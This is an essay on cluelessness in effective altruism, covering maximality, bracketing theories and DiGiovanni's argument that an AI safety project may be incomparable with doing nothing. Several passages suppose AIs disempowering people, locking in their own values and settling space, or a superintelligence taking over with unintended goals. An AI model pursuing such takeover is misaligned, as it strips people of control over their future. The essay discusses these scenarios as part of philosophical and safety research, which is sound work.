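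More research on nets would hardly help. For its 2026 grant, GiveWell concentrated on how well nets prevent malaria, how many children in each area catch malaria or die of it, and how long the nets last. Better answers to these questions would narrow the estimate of deaths averted, but the range for the total effect would stay almost as wide.

As for the fourth premise, Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, objects that Mogensen never directly argues that maximality is better than trusting one's informal judgement about what does good. This is only partly fair, because Mogensen does compare maximality with E-admissibility and worst-case choice. He thinks worst-case choice demands extreme pessimism, and he finds it odd that E-admissibility can permit an option against each of two alternatives separately but forbid it when both are available.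 He also claims E-admissibility, unlike maximality, forbids the common choices with Ellsberg's marbles. This seems wrong, because the two rules permit the same choices between any two options. For the same reason, a donor who prefers E-admissibility reaches the same verdict as one who prefers maximality when AMF and Make-A-Wish are the only charities available.

Mogensen argues more generally that when the donor's credence functions disagree, any rule that produces a preference has to overrule some of the donor's own admissible estimates. The midpoint rule, for example, would have to do this to rank the two gifts. Critics of maximality reply that overruling a few estimates is sometimes sensible, but Mogensen says only that nobody can rule maximality out. Buhler is right that none of this addresses informal judgement. However, an informal judgement about total consequences would have to be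 reliable over thousands of years, and Mogensen notes that people's hunches about what works are unreliable even where someone can check them.

### Are the nets plainly better?

Many readers will doubt each of the four premises more than they doubt that nets are better than a day with Batman, and will conclude that one of the premises must be false. Mogensen himself is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct. He compares himself to a philosopher who can't answer a sceptical argument but doesn't accept its conclusion. Buhler objects that Mogensen gives no reason for this belief, even though his own paper suggests that it is arbitrary.

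A strong conviction can be good evidence against a premise, but only if it is about the same thing as the argument. Few people have any conviction about whether the descendants of the children saved will do more good than harm by the year 3000. They feel sure that saving a child from malaria does more for the people it reaches than granting a wish does, and Mogensen agrees.

Greaves raises a different doubt, that donors who feel paralysed may be making a mistake. People choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children also have reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and anyone who froze at every such decision would seem unwell. She may be right, but this doesn't count against Mogensen's conclusion, since maximality permits the donor to give to either charity and doesn't require her to hesitate.

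Greaves thinks that maximality misses something about the donor's discomfort. Maximality seems to put the donor in the position of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good bales of hay when it could have eaten either. By the small-improvement test, her options, unlike the bales, aren't equal, but that doesn't explain why she should feel uneasy about picking one. To capture the unease, Greaves suggests a rule under which it is indeterminate whether either gift is permissible.

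### Bracketing

The argument and the conviction about nets are compatible if a donor's reasons don't all have to come from an estimate of total consequences. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop a theory on which they don't in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. On this theory, she should choose based on the consequences she isn't clueless about and set aside, or "bracket", the others. She knows that the nets are better for the children who would otherwise catch malaria and that the wish is better for the sick child. If she is clueless about how the gifts affect everyone else, she should choose the nets. The theory is about what she ought to do when she can't compare the totals, so it doesn't imply that the nets have the better total consequences.

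The theory has two versions. *Bottom-up bracketing* considers people one at a time, drops everyone for whom the two options are incomparable, and adds up the gains and losses of the rest. *Top-down bracketing* looks for groups whose combined welfare is comparable under the two options but would become incomparable if anyone else were added. One option ranks above another only if at least one of these groups favours it and none favours the other option. Both versions are meant to recommend the nets, but they disagree in the following example, where the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1.

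| Welfare of | Option A, rain | Option A, no rain | Option B, rain | Option B, no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

A is better for person 1 whatever the probability of rain. For person 2, A is better only if that probability is above 2/3, and for person 3 only if it is below 1/3. Bottom-up bracketing therefore drops persons 2 and 3 and recommends A. Top-down bracketing can keep all three people because their total is 20 under B and 11 under A on every probability function, so it recommends B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up version can recommend an option with the lower total in every state of the world.

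*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version, which they rejected. The pseudonymous essay shared second place among 76 entries in a competition for critiques of cluelessness. Its main idea is that reasons to help come from individual people. Person 1 could object to B, but persons 2 and 3 couldn't object to A, because neither can say that B is better for them. The top-down version lets these two outvote person 1 even though neither has a complaint.

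The essay also uses an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which an infinite line of people contains exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone gains 100 units, the line still has exactly one person at every level, yet everyone is better off. This is a good argument for keeping track of who gains, but it doesn't settle whether to drop doubtful cases one at a time or to combine them first.

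Mogensen, one of the judges, raised a sharper objection, reported in the announcement by Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*. Let "Twiggy" name whoever would have a welfare of 20 under B, which is person 3 if it rains and person 2 if it doesn't. Twiggy gets 0 under A whatever the weather, and so does have a complaint against A. The remaining person gets 10 under A and 0 under B. Counted this way, A is better for two people, by 1 and 10, and worse for Twiggy by 20, so bottom-up bracketing recommends B. A defender can reply that persons 2 and 3 are real people and "Twiggy" is only a description. This reply is convincing for people who are already alive, but a donor can pick out people who will be born in 300 years only by description.

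Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author of the bracketing paper and another of the judges, had doubted in earlier work that there was a principled way to decide which effects to set aside. A donor could bracket the long-run effects and keep the lives saved. She could also bracket everything except one possible future, full of happy people, that her gift makes slightly less likely. Impartial Partially replies that treating each person as a unit removes this choice, because all the effects on one person, near and distant, count together.

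DiGiovanni also wondered whether a verdict reached by bracketing is as urgent as one in which the other effects cancel out. Impartial Partially replies with the example of a gift that saves a life and later has even chances of causing an enormous benefit or an enormous harm. Most people would make that gift, even though the later effect is sure to matter more than the life. But that gift has the higher expected value once everything is counted, and the bracketing donor can't say the same about the nets. She has a reason to choose them, but it is weaker than a reason based on everything she cares about.

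Both versions can also rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, because they may set aside different people in each comparison. Kollin and colleagues answer that a natural extension of bracketing to series of choices protects people who follow it from money pumps.

### People who may never exist

Bracketing helps the donor only if she is clueless about everyone outside the direct beneficiaries. In his comments on the winning essays, DiGiovanni doubts that she is, because a gift to AMF seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, though the balance is unknown. Many of these people will exist only if she makes one particular gift, for the same reason that helping the old lady across the road changes which children are born.

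Suppose the nets are better by 31 units for a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and the wish is better by 1 unit for the sick child. The nets are also better for a future person F, and the wish for a future person G, each by between 1 and 50 units, with the two amounts varying independently. Bottom-up bracketing keeps everyone, because it is clear which gift is better for each person. But the total advantage of the nets then ranges from −19 to 79 units, so the gifts are incomparable. Under top-down bracketing, the nets are better for the group made up of F and the two children, and the wish is better for the group made up of G and the sick child. Adding anyone else to either group makes the comparison unclear, so this version gives no verdict either.

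Someone could avoid the problem by denying that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Happy future people whose existence depends on the gift would then not count, and the nets might again be the better choice. Impartial Partially finds this implausible for lives of terrible suffering, which surely count against the gift that leads to them. The commenter Michael St Jules proposed pairing each possible person with a similar one who would exist under the other option, so that most pairs can be ignored. Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the bracketing paper, thinks such pairings fit badly with a theory based on individual people. Clifton has also suggested applying bracketing to regions of space and time. A given region might contain a happy person whichever gift the donor makes, so she is clueless about which gift is better for that region and can set it aside. This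 seems to give the intuitive verdict on the nets, but he admits that regions don't seem to matter morally.

Impartial Partially accepts that there may be no verdict on the actual choice between charities, and holds that a theory shouldn't supply one when people's interests really conflict. In the example, both versions would recommend the nets if they were ahead by more than 49 units for the two children combined, because no admissible combination of F's gain and G's loss could outweigh that lead. If there will be as many future people as Bostrom projects, no gift to a charity is likely to do enough direct good to have a decisive lead.

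## An AI safety project that might backfire

A donor who can't tell whether malaria nets do more good than granted wishes could instead fund work meant to improve the long-run future, rather than work that affects it by accident. AI safety research is a common suggestion, because it aims to stop advanced AI from taking control of the future away from people. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) examines one such project and concludes that it is incomparable with doing nothing for anyone who gives weight to every being it could affect, however distant.

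### Three premises

In 2026 he restated the general argument behind the example:

1. *Normative premise.* To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences of both, would give the preferred action the higher expected value.
2. *Conceptual premise.* If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no argument for expecting her idealised self to put one action ahead, or to put them exactly level. The actions are then incomparable.
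3. *Empirical premise.* Because of unawareness, people's understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

"Expect" is much weaker than "know". An idealised self might predict how a coin will land, but an ordinary person who can't predict it can still evaluate a bet on it. If she has exactly as much reason to think that her idealised self would value the bet at 10 as at −10, she should expect a value of 0. The conceptual premise rules out both exact expected values and acting on a best guess about which action is better as a fallback. The empirical premise is still needed to show that real choices are affected.

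DiGiovanni's conclusion is narrower than it sounds. He accepts that people have impartial reasons for particular actions, such as the lives a gift would save, but he denies that these reasons outweigh the ones on the other side. He also allows for other kinds of reasons, and he told dan.pandori that he doesn't favour inaction. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges of the 2026 competition for critiques of cluelessness withheld its largest prize, worth up to $50,000, and that the essays had not significantly changed the judges' minds. This is weak evidence for the argument, since the judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, who had all helped to develop the case for cluelessness.

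### Unawareness and ordinary uncertainty

Someone who is merely uncertain can still weigh outcomes against each other. Suppose that action B saves two more lives than action A in one possible world, and that A saves one more life than B in another world that is three times as likely. She can work out that A has better expected consequences without knowing which world is real. Someone who is unaware can't do this calculation. When she thinks of "a future run by benevolent people", her vague description fits countless worlds of very different value, and other worlds have never occurred to her.

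In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) say they think ordinary expected value can cope with this. They argue that the best options for society are those with the best effects on the far future, and they take the problem of unawareness seriously. In their example, a medieval person who wanted to help future generations might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because nobody had yet thought of an industrial revolution. But they treat a vague scenario as another kind of missing information. They suggest that a person add a "catch-all" state for everything she hasn't thought of, and they point out that a choice can be rational given what she knows now even if further thought would change it.

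DiGiovanni also uses a catch-all. He objects that nobody has grounds for giving one particular value to it or to any of the vague scenarios, so he works with many values at once.

### One expected value for each distribution

He first lists coarse hypotheses and adds the catch-all. One hypothesis might be that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, takes over with goals its makers didn't intend. He then splits each hypothesis into finer versions, which stand in for the many worlds it covers. In one version of the takeover, the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips, and in another it leaves people 1% of what it could have taken.

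Each finer version then gets an exact value. The person also needs probabilities for the finer versions, given the action she is considering, and she uses a set of distributions because her evidence doesn't single one out. In DiGiovanni's illustration, one distribution gives the paperclip version 0.8 and the other version 0.2, and a second distribution reverses the figures. She then calculates the action's expected value under each distribution. DiGiovanni calls the resulting set *unawareness-inclusive expected value*, which can be shortened to extended expected value. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher on every distribution, as under maximality.

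Suppose the paperclip version is worth 0 and the other version is worth 1. Doing nothing has an expected value of 0.2 on one distribution and 0.8 on the other. If a policy moves 0.1 of probability from the paperclip version to the other one, its expected values are 0.3 and 0.9. The policy is better by 0.1 on both distributions, so it dominates doing nothing even though their ranges of expected value overlap. Extended expected value therefore makes some actions incomparable, but not all. It does so when the distributions disagree about which way an action shifts the probabilities, or about which of two coarse futures is better.

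The finer versions stand in for worlds that nobody can picture in full, so their exact values are arbitrary too. DiGiovanni admits this and defends the method as the least bad way to formalise a vague state of mind. He also notes that a person could assign an exact probability to every coarse hypothesis and still face the problem, because she could be unsure how to weigh the finer versions within each one.

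### Four futures

He assumes that civilisation will soon settle into one of a few lasting states. For simplicity, he also assumes that the project changes only how likely each state is, not how good it would be. All the ranges below are his.

| Future | What happens | Change in probability due to the project | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | AIs that have disempowered people fix their own values for good and settle space | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
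| Benevolent | Relatively benevolent people do so | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | Relatively malevolent people do so | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | Anything else, including the catch-all | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The value of the Rogue future runs from 0 to 1 by definition, which fixes the units for the rest. The project is meant to make this future less likely, but it could do the opposite. AI companies might grow complacent once they have better safety methods, and the research might speed up AI development. The project might also attract people who would have reduced the danger more by doing something else.

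The project might also make a war fought with new weapons of mass destruction more or less likely, by changing how companies and countries race to build AI. If nobody from Earth settled space after such a war, an alien civilisation might do so instead, and nobody knows whether that would be better or worse.

The value of the Benevolent future has a wide range because good intentions don't guarantee a good result. DiGiovanni wonders how much people would reflect before permanently fixing their values, how cooperative they would be, and whether our species is unusually stubborn about philosophy. The lowest value of the Benevolent future is therefore below the highest value of the Rogue future.

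### Six settings

The project's net effect is the change in each future's probability multiplied by that future's value, summed over the four futures. DiGiovanni picks six combinations from his ranges, arranged in three pairs. Each cell below shows one of these products.

| Setting | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 × 0.7 | 0.01 × 2.0 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | +0.0058 |
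| 2 | −0.02 × 0.7 | 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | −0.0122 |
| 3 | −0.005 × 0 | 0.01 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.01 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.005 × 0 | 0.01 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.02 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 5 | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.002 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| 6 | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0004 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0.0016 × −0.2 | −0.0003 |

In settings 1 and 2 the project does what its supporters want and cuts the probability of the Rogue future by two percentage points. One of those points goes to Benevolent, 0.9 to Other and 0.1 to Malevolent. In setting 1, the change in Rogue contributes −0.014 to expected value, Benevolent contributes +0.020, and Other and Malevolent together contribute −0.0002, for a total of +0.0058. Setting 2 changes only the value of the Benevolent future, from 2.0 to 0.2, which reduces its contribution to +0.002 and the total to −0.0122. The total is positive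 only if the value of the Benevolent future is above 1.42.

Someone who is sure that a future run by benevolent people is better than one run by rogue AIs can exclude setting 2, where they are worth 0.2 and 0.7, just as Walley's football fan could exclude some combinations of win, draw and loss. But even if both futures are worth 0.7, the project comes out at −0.0072, because half of the probability it takes from the Rogue future goes to futures that are worth less.

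In settings 3 and 4, the question is whether the project makes the Rogue future more or less likely. The Rogue future is worth 0 here, so making it more likely does harm only by taking probability from Other, which is worth 0.5. If the other figures stay fixed, the project must cut the probability of the Rogue future by more than 0.4 percentage points to do any good, partly because it also makes the Malevolent future more likely.

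In settings 5 and 6, the project reduces the probability of the Rogue future by the same small amount. In setting 5 all of that probability goes to the Benevolent future, but in setting 6 four fifths of it goes to Other. On these values, the project does good only if more than three eighths of that probability goes to the Benevolent future.

DiGiovanni uses two terms, which he credits to Anni Leskelä, for the properties these pairs test. A project has *outcome robustness* if changing its target in the intended direction would be good, and settings 1 and 2 differ on this. It has *implementation robustness* if it would change the target that way without side effects that outweigh the benefit, and the settings in each of the other two pairs differ on this. People who check only one of the two properties can easily conclude that a project is safe.

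In another of his examples, Benevolent is clearly better than Rogue, and Rogue is clearly better than Malevolent. Suppose a project moves 10 points of probability from Rogue to Benevolent and 1 point from Rogue to Malevolent. If Rogue is worth 0.5, Benevolent 1.5 and Malevolent −0.5, the project gains 0.10 and loses 0.01. If Benevolent is worth only 0.55, the project gains 0.005 and still loses 0.01. The project is therefore good on the first set of values and bad on the second, although the ranking of the futures is the same on both.

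### What made-up numbers can prove

DiGiovanni says his numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and he means this to support his case. If someone objects that the ranges are arbitrary, he answers that a single figure would be even more arbitrary.

The table shows that a person whose ranges are about this wide can't rank the project against doing nothing, but it can't show that anyone's ranges ought to be this wide. DiGiovanni chose the six settings to illustrate changes of sign, so the even split between gains and losses doesn't mean that the project is as likely to do harm as good.

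If someone thinks the ranges are too wide and is confident that the Benevolent future is worth at least 1.5, settings 1 and 2 no longer disagree. But the other pairs still do for some values in DiGiovanni's ranges. If Benevolent is worth 1.5, Other 1.25 and Malevolent −0.25, settings 3 and 4 give +0.00125 and −0.01125. If Benevolent is worth 1.5 and Rogue 0.25, with Other still at −0.2, settings 5 and 6 give +0.0025 and about −0.0002. To make the project dominate, she would have to narrow the ranges for several factors at once, and narrowing where the probability goes would help most.

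Correcting one weakness in the model could favour the project. For simplicity, DiGiovanni assumes that the values of the four futures vary independently, so that any value for one can go with any value for another. But the comparison depends on how the values vary together, as it did with the two bets on one urn, and a person may know of connections that rule out some of the bad combinations. For example, if it is hard to make good use of space, a future run by people and a future run by AIs might both be disappointing.

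DiGiovanni invites critics to build a more detailed model that would allow comparisons, but he doubts they can. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 categories, and each would need its own probability and value. People can handle only a few such questions, and every resulting category still covers scenarios they haven't thought of.

### Averaging the estimates

The usual response to conflicting estimates is to combine them. *Resource guide* (DiGiovanni, 2025), an index of objections to his argument, lists the suggestion to "just take the midpoint". He replies that the weights in any average would be as arbitrary as a single estimate.

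His table illustrates this. The average of the six net effects is −0.0016, so someone who weights the settings equally should reject the project. If she gives setting 1 half of the weight and each of the others a tenth, the average is +0.0014 and she should support it. She could also ignore the settings and use the midpoint of each range. The project then lowers the probability of the Rogue future by 0.005 and raises Benevolent and Other by 0.0025 each. With values of 0.5 for Rogue, 1.1 for Benevolent and 0.65 for Other, the net effect is +0.0019.

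The midpoints are the most defensible of these options, since they don't depend on six settings chosen to make a point. The result also has some margin, since the highest value of the Benevolent future would have to fall from 2 to 0.5 before the total reached zero. But a person who relies on this result has to believe that the midpoint is the right summary of each range, and she has no evidence about these futures that supports this. DiGiovanni adds that the ends of the ranges are too vague to support an exact average even if everyone agreed on how to average.

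This last point is open to Carr's objection that a range is as arbitrary as a number. DiGiovanni answers that some vagueness at the edges is unavoidable, but that taking an average adds another arbitrary choice, which is how to weight the values in the range. He is right that the edges and the weights matter differently in this example. Settings 1 and 2 change sign at 1.42, well inside the range from 0.2 to 2, so moving either end slightly would leave them in conflict. A person can't change the weights as freely without changing the verdict.

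A supporter of the project might say that her intuitions are evidence even if she can't justify exact weights. DiGiovanni agrees. But she also has reasons to think that intuitions about the distant future reflect things other than the truth, such as what her friends believe, and it is unclear how to balance these reasons. On his view, the options were not tied, so her intuitions don't act as a tiebreaker. They shift the range of expected values by an uncertain amount, and the range still includes both positive and negative values.

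### Letting the unknowns cancel

Another response counts the known effects as before and treats the unknown ones as balanced, as Greaves did for the old lady crossing the road. The unknown effects would then add nothing to the project's expected value.

DiGiovanni argues that discovering one of the unknown effects undermines this balance. His example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences. A campaigner assumes that the unknown effects cancel out, then realises that her campaign could help hostile AIs take over by winning them human sympathy. She now has to ask whether other unknown effects are also worse than she had assumed. To update properly, she would need to know how likely she was to think of this danger if the unknown effects were mostly bad, and how likely if they were mostly good. It is hard to see where she could get those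 probabilities.

People also don't come across considerations at random. Someone keen to act may think more readily of reasons why a project would work, while someone anxious may think more readily of dangers, and what they happen to read influences both. Suppose a researcher has thought of ten equally important effects, seven good and three bad. If good and bad effects come to mind equally easily, the ones she has missed are probably mostly good too. But if good effects come to mind three times as easily, there are about nine bad effects for every seven good ones overall. Bad effects outnumber good ones once good effects come to mind more than about 2.3 times as easily. Even if she doesn't know which way she is biased, she isn't entitled to assume that she has no bias.

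This reply is persuasive against an exact balance, but a range that includes both signs needs more support. Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026) collected questions about the argument in *AMA*. One reader, Robert Jones, who was posting for Anthropic's AI model Claude, brought up Joyce's urn of coins whose biases balance out. He asked why lopsided distributions belong in the representor for unknown effects if they don't belong in it for the urn. He also asked whether a distribution needs something in its favour, or whether it is enough that nothing rules it out.

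DiGiovanni accepted neither standard exactly. He suggested setting credences as a Bayesian would and, wherever the choice among several distributions seems arbitrary, including them all. He also thinks a person can have general reasons to doubt that the unknown effects are balanced without being able to name any of those effects. That is plausible, since selective attention is such a reason. Jones then asked whether the spread should be limited by how much such biases could plausibly matter. This matters because a large enough known benefit could outweigh a limited spread. DiGiovanni allows that there may be weak limits, but he thinks they don't settle whether the project's expected effect is positive or negative.

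History might help to settle how wide the spread should be. DiGiovanni points to cases in which a new consideration reversed the apparent effect of an action. For instance, campaigners thought it clearly good to persuade people to eat less beef until they realised that people might switch to chicken, which would mean many more animals suffering for the same amount of meat. Tremlett and DiGiovanni record the doubts of commenter Ben West, who had read about the problem in a 2007 post and sees it as a known risk that people misjudged. He also remembers someone warning him in 2015 that raising the alarm about AI could backfire by drawing attention to it. In his experience, people at effective altruism conferences now discuss more precise versions of ideas from 2016 and rarely anything entirely new.

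DiGiovanni answers that many people knew of these dangers only vaguely and underrated them because they couldn't picture how the harm would happen, which he also counts as unawareness. But if that is what happened, the cases are better evidence that people misjudge vague risks than that they miss decisive considerations altogether. Another commenter thought such a young movement was the wrong place to look, and mentioned the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while seeking eternal life. West agreed that his failure to find good recent examples didn't rule out future ones.

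### Which functions are unreasonable

Greaves and MacAskill deal with imprecision more directly. They start with surveys in which experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1% and 10%. To be cautious, they assume a chance of 0.1% this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred of these catastrophes. That would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, or by 1 in a trillion for each $100. With 10<sup>24</sup> expected future lives, each $100 is worth a trillion lives, or 100 lives on their lowest estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>. The same $100 spent on nets saves about 0.025 lives.

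Greaves and MacAskill find that the nets are the better option only if they combine the lowest estimate of future lives with a catastrophe risk of 0.001% and assume that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. Each $100 then adds an expected 0.001 lives. They consider this combination unreasonable. They also think that no reasonable representor contains any function that gives such a low figure, though they admit that this is less clear than the claim that nobody should adopt the figure as a single exact estimate.

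DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such work could backfire. Even the figure they reject, 0.001 lives, is a benefit. Every factor in their calculation is positive, so the result is always a benefit, and the calculation can't test for backfire.

Now suppose that the $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing one that wouldn't otherwise have happened. On the estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, each $100 spent reduces the expected number of future lives by a trillion. A larger future increases the possible harm and the possible benefit in the same proportion, so the size of the future can't determine which is greater. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the spending dominates doing nothing only if every probability function in the representor makes preventing one more likely than causing one.

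Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to be counterproductive. This is a good answer to someone who holds that view as her settled estimate. But DiGiovanni needs only one admissible function on which harm is more likely, and it is harder to show that such a function is unreasonable than to show that it isn't the best one. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures also make his task easier. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the median in the surveys, and the spending prevents one catastrophe in a hundred, it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing one. A function on which the spending is more likely than that to cause a catastrophe needs a much more definite story about how, though.

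They also favour AI safety because its value doesn't depend on whether human extinction is bad. The future will probably contain a vast population whether or not AIs take over, so the work affects how good those lives are. The argument can therefore appeal to people who see nothing bad in there being fewer future lives. But it also depends on comparing two crowded futures that nobody can describe in detail, and settings 1 and 2 disagree about such comparisons.

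If no direct project is good enough, Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research to find a better one, or investing the money until one appears. DiGiovanni thinks these options have the same problem. For example, other donors might copy the one who saves, leaving an urgent project without money. Even a reliably good option need not be the one to choose. A project worth exactly 1 on every probability function is better than doing nothing, but it is incomparable with a project whose value ranges from −5 to 10 across those functions.

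A good project's value can also become uncertain if it interferes with someone else's uncertain project. Suppose a grant is worth exactly 3 in itself but leads another donor, Bob, to drop a project whose expected value ranges from −4 to 10, depending on the credence function. The grant's net expected value is then −7 on the function most favourable to Bob's project and 7 on the least favourable.

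## A sandwich, a war forecast and the far future: how much imprecision is too much

Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's verdict on the AI safety project may wonder how she can justify eating a sandwich. She can't give an exact probability that it will kill her, and it might be dangerous in a way she has never thought of, yet eating it is clearly better than going hungry. Predicting when a war will end is harder, though skilled forecasters do much better than chance at such questions. Choosing the policy that will make the far future better is harder still, and DiGiovanni holds that these options are incomparable. All three judgments involve imprecision and some unawareness, so he has to explain why these undermine only the last.

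One option can be clearly better than another even when the range of probabilities is wide. Suppose the chance that a sandwich is fatal lies somewhere between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, a hundredfold range. If lunch is worth 1 unit and death is a loss of a million, the expected loss from eating is between 0.001 and 0.1 units, so eating is better by at least 0.9. This conclusion would change only if the chance of death could exceed 1 in a million.

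A fairly narrow range of probabilities can make two options incomparable. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a war ends this year at 30% to 40%. A ticket that pays 100 if it does is worth buying at a price of 20 and not worth buying at 50, but at 35, buying and not buying are incomparable. Comparability depends on the degree of imprecision, which is hard to judge when nobody has calculated the range.

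### What makes a comparison arbitrary

DiGiovanni states the threshold in two ways. In one, a comparison is arbitrary when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in a coarse model, such as how much weight to give each detailed version of "a future run by benevolent people". If every reasonable way of filling in the details gives the same verdict, the coarseness doesn't matter. In his table for the AI safety project, the verdict changes depending on how the details are filled in.

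That leaves open what makes a choice of details arbitrary. DiGiovanni also calls a comparison arbitrary when a person has, on balance, no more justification for one verdict than for another, which helps. "Exactly equal" has to count as one of the verdicts. Someone betting on a fair coin has no more reason to expect heads than tails, but the symmetry gives her an excellent reason to value the two bets equally, so her indifference isn't arbitrary. In the cases that interest DiGiovanni, the reasons on the two sides are unlike each other and nobody knows how to weigh them, so a tie is no better supported than a preference.

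Michael Dickens, who entered an essay in the 2026 competition, took this to be a demand for rigour. He pointed out that mathematicians often see a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. He also used a well-known puzzle about a selfish man dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who can read faces will rescue him only if he sincerely promises to pay her later. According to most formal decision theories, he will have no reason to pay once he is safe, so he can't make the promise sincerely and the driver leaves him there. Ordinary people see at once that he should promise and then pay. Dickens concluded that people can have good reasons they can't state.

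DiGiovanni agrees that a reason can be informal. He asks only that a person have more justification for her verdict than for the opposite one, and a hunch can provide that if she has grounds to trust it. Mathematicians have grounds to trust their hunches about conjectures because they or their colleagues later prove or refute many of them, but nobody has checked anyone's hunches about which policies turn out best after a thousand years.

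A person could also try to avoid the weighing by comparing only the reasons she has identified, and prefer A if she has a good reason for it and has found nothing of similar weight against it. People are confident in this way that the sun will rise tomorrow, although they haven't surveyed every process that might stop it. DiGiovanni replies that he suspends judgment because he thinks there are positive arguments that the considerations people have missed, or have only vaguely imagined, include weighty ones on both sides. He isn't relying on the mere possibility of unknown reasons, and the sunrise is a different case because nobody has a similar argument about it.

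### Mechanisms and track records

Most people never calculate a range before they act. DiGiovanni thinks they can often trust their intuition that the imprecision is small, provided they understand the mechanisms that produce the consequences and have a record of success in similar cases.

A sandwich passes both tests. People know what bread does in the body, and the evidence gives them no reason to suppose that a hidden mechanism makes an ordinary sandwich deadly. They also have long experience of eating lunch. Surprises in everyday matters are usually minor variations on what people believed and seldom complete reversals.

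Dickens doubts that the tests work. By definition, nobody understands a mechanism that nobody has thought of, so understanding can't limit how much it might matter. Relying on the record also takes a leap, because nobody has eaten this particular sandwich before. On his view, "my unawareness about sandwiches is too small to matter" and "my best guess about the far future is good enough" are leaps of the same kind.

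He is right that understanding the known mechanisms doesn't limit the risk from unknown ones, but a track record does. If a million people have eaten similar sandwiches and none has died of it, we can be about 95% confident that the risk is below 3 in a million. That limit covers every cause of death, including ones nobody has imagined. It rests on the modest assumption that the next sandwich resembles the others. We have no such record for policies that shape the whole future, because nobody has observed all the effects of one.

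DiGiovanni thinks the far future fails both tests. He lists poorly understood questions that could matter enormously, such as how AIs far more capable than people would respond to safety measures, whether such AIs would fight one another, and how a civilisation would revise its values after settling space. He also thinks the record counts against trusting intuition. Besides the reversals over beef and early warnings about AI, he cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that preventing an early nuclear war might be bad, because a war fought with weaker weapons might frighten people into preventing a far more destructive one later. People who try to do the most good have also kept discovering larger groups to care about. Many started with the global poor, then noticed that farmed animals outnumber people, wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and future beings may outnumber them all.

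These cases show that a confident intuition about total consequences can have the wrong sign, and they give someone who relies on such an intuition no record of success to cite. They don't show how often such intuitions fail, since nobody has listed the occasions when further thought didn't change the verdict.

The length of time involved doesn't separate the cases. DiGiovanni thinks developments in AI could settle the character of the future within five to ten years, an outcome known as *lock-in*. If technology accelerates enough, a person today may know as little about those years as someone in 1900 knew about the following century.

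Still, whether two actions are comparable can depend on how much of the future counts. Vasco Grilo, who has questioned DiGiovanni in online comments, asked him to compare torturing someone for a minute with listening to music for a minute. DiGiovanni said he would be very confident that music is better if nothing after that minute counted. When all consequences count, he accepts that even an atrocity can be incomparable with an alternative in total welfare, and he rules it out for other moral reasons, including conscience. He says someone could, in principle, model longer and longer periods to find the point at which the two actions become incomparable.

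Whether it ever breaks down depends on how quickly the later effects shrink. Suppose an action does 10 units of good this year, and its effects in each later year could be anything from −1 to 1. If we count more than ten later years, the total could be negative. But if the range of possible effects shrinks by a fifth each year, the later effects add up to at most 5 in either direction, so the total is always between 5 and 15. Grilo believes that real effects shrink like this and become negligible after about a century.

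DiGiovanni answers that an action might tip the world into one locked-in future rather than another, and that this difference would never fade. Grilo thinks the chance of that is astronomically small, and that if one action didn't bring about a lock-in, something else would soon bring about a similar one. The small chance doesn't help him much, because the stakes are astronomically large, so his case depends on the claim that the eventual lock-in would be about equally good either way. There is no record to check that claim against.

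### How finely people can forecast

War forecasts fall between the sandwich and the far future, and they can be scored for accuracy, unlike judgments about the far future. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 participants put exact probabilities on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Many intelligence analysts avoid exact figures because they think these add arbitrary detail to a gut feeling.

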